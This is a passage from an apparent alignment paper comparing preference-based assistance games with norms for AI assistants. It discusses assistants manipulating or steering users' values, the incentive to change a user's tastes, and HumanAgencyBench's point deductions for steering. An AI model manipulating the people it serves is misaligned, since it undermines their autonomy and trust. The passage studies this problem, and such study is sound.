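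An assistant's role can settle some of these cases, because it adds facts that the reward numbers leave out. People who sign up with a personal trainer expect to be nudged to exercise, but people don't sign up for a news feed to have their views changed, so the trainer and the feed can have different duties even if their reward numbers are the same. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case because its role is vague. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good one would admit uncertainty about what the person wants and help her think through hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would also let her values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and it would respect other people. They don't offer this as a final list, and they think everyone affected should negotiate the standards.

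Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate chatbot answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. On this view, developers already train models towards norms and mistakenly describe those norms as preferences.

Researchers have also begun to turn such norms into tests. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well assistants support their users' agency, deducts five points for pressing a user to abandon a stated value and three for subtler steering, including counterarguments the user didn't ask for. It deducts seven points for not pointing out a factual error. An assistant that follows both rules would correct Bob's facts and leave his values alone. But the penalty for unrequested counterarguments seems too strict. A good friend sometimes volunteers one, and an assistant that never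 did would tend to keep people as they are.

Sharma and colleagues drew the line differently when they looked for conversations in which users adopted an AI's values. They excluded "genuine moral learning", in which someone reflects on what the AI said and comes to a new view that feels authentically hers. This allows for a change of mind, but a victim of successful manipulation would also feel that her new view was her own, so the test has to rest mainly on whether she really reflected.

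### What a preference-based designer can reply

One reply is that norms of this kind are preferences too, since people care about how others influence them. When asked what they wanted from AI, 18% of the respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objected to systems that are biased or influence users' opinions. This was the most commonly rejected trait, followed by imitating human behaviour at 5%. A reward that scores whole histories could include such wishes, though the $R_\theta$ of a DR-MDP can't. The norms of a good assistant might then be little more than a summary of what most people want from one.

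I think this reply mostly succeeds on the question of what an assistance game can represent, but norms still have a practical advantage. Few people have told their assistant which kinds of persuasion they accept, and persuasion can change what they would accept. A general norm gives the assistant a default that no single user has to state and that the assistant can't change by influencing the user.

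The designer can also use a richer model of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single reward number forces people to compare things they find incomparable, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that an assistance game doesn't have to assume everything is comparable. Or the designer can fall back on ParetoUD, which needs no outside standard. But ParetoUD keeps Diana's trainer silent, while a norm for trainers would not.

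Norms have the same weakness, though less directly. They come from people's judgements, and an assistant that talks to hundreds of millions of people could gradually change what they consider good assistance. Within a single conversation, however, the standard is already in place and the user can't alter it, which gives the same protection that the 2016 model got from drawing $\theta$ before the first move. The definition of an assistance game allows $\theta$ to stand for such a standard, with the user's changing tastes treated as part of the world. The assistant would then gain by changing the user's tastes only where doing so counted as good assistance under the standard. To learn the standard, the assistant would need a model of how people's judgements of good assistance relate to it, and those judgements can be mistaken, poorly informed or swayed by flattery.
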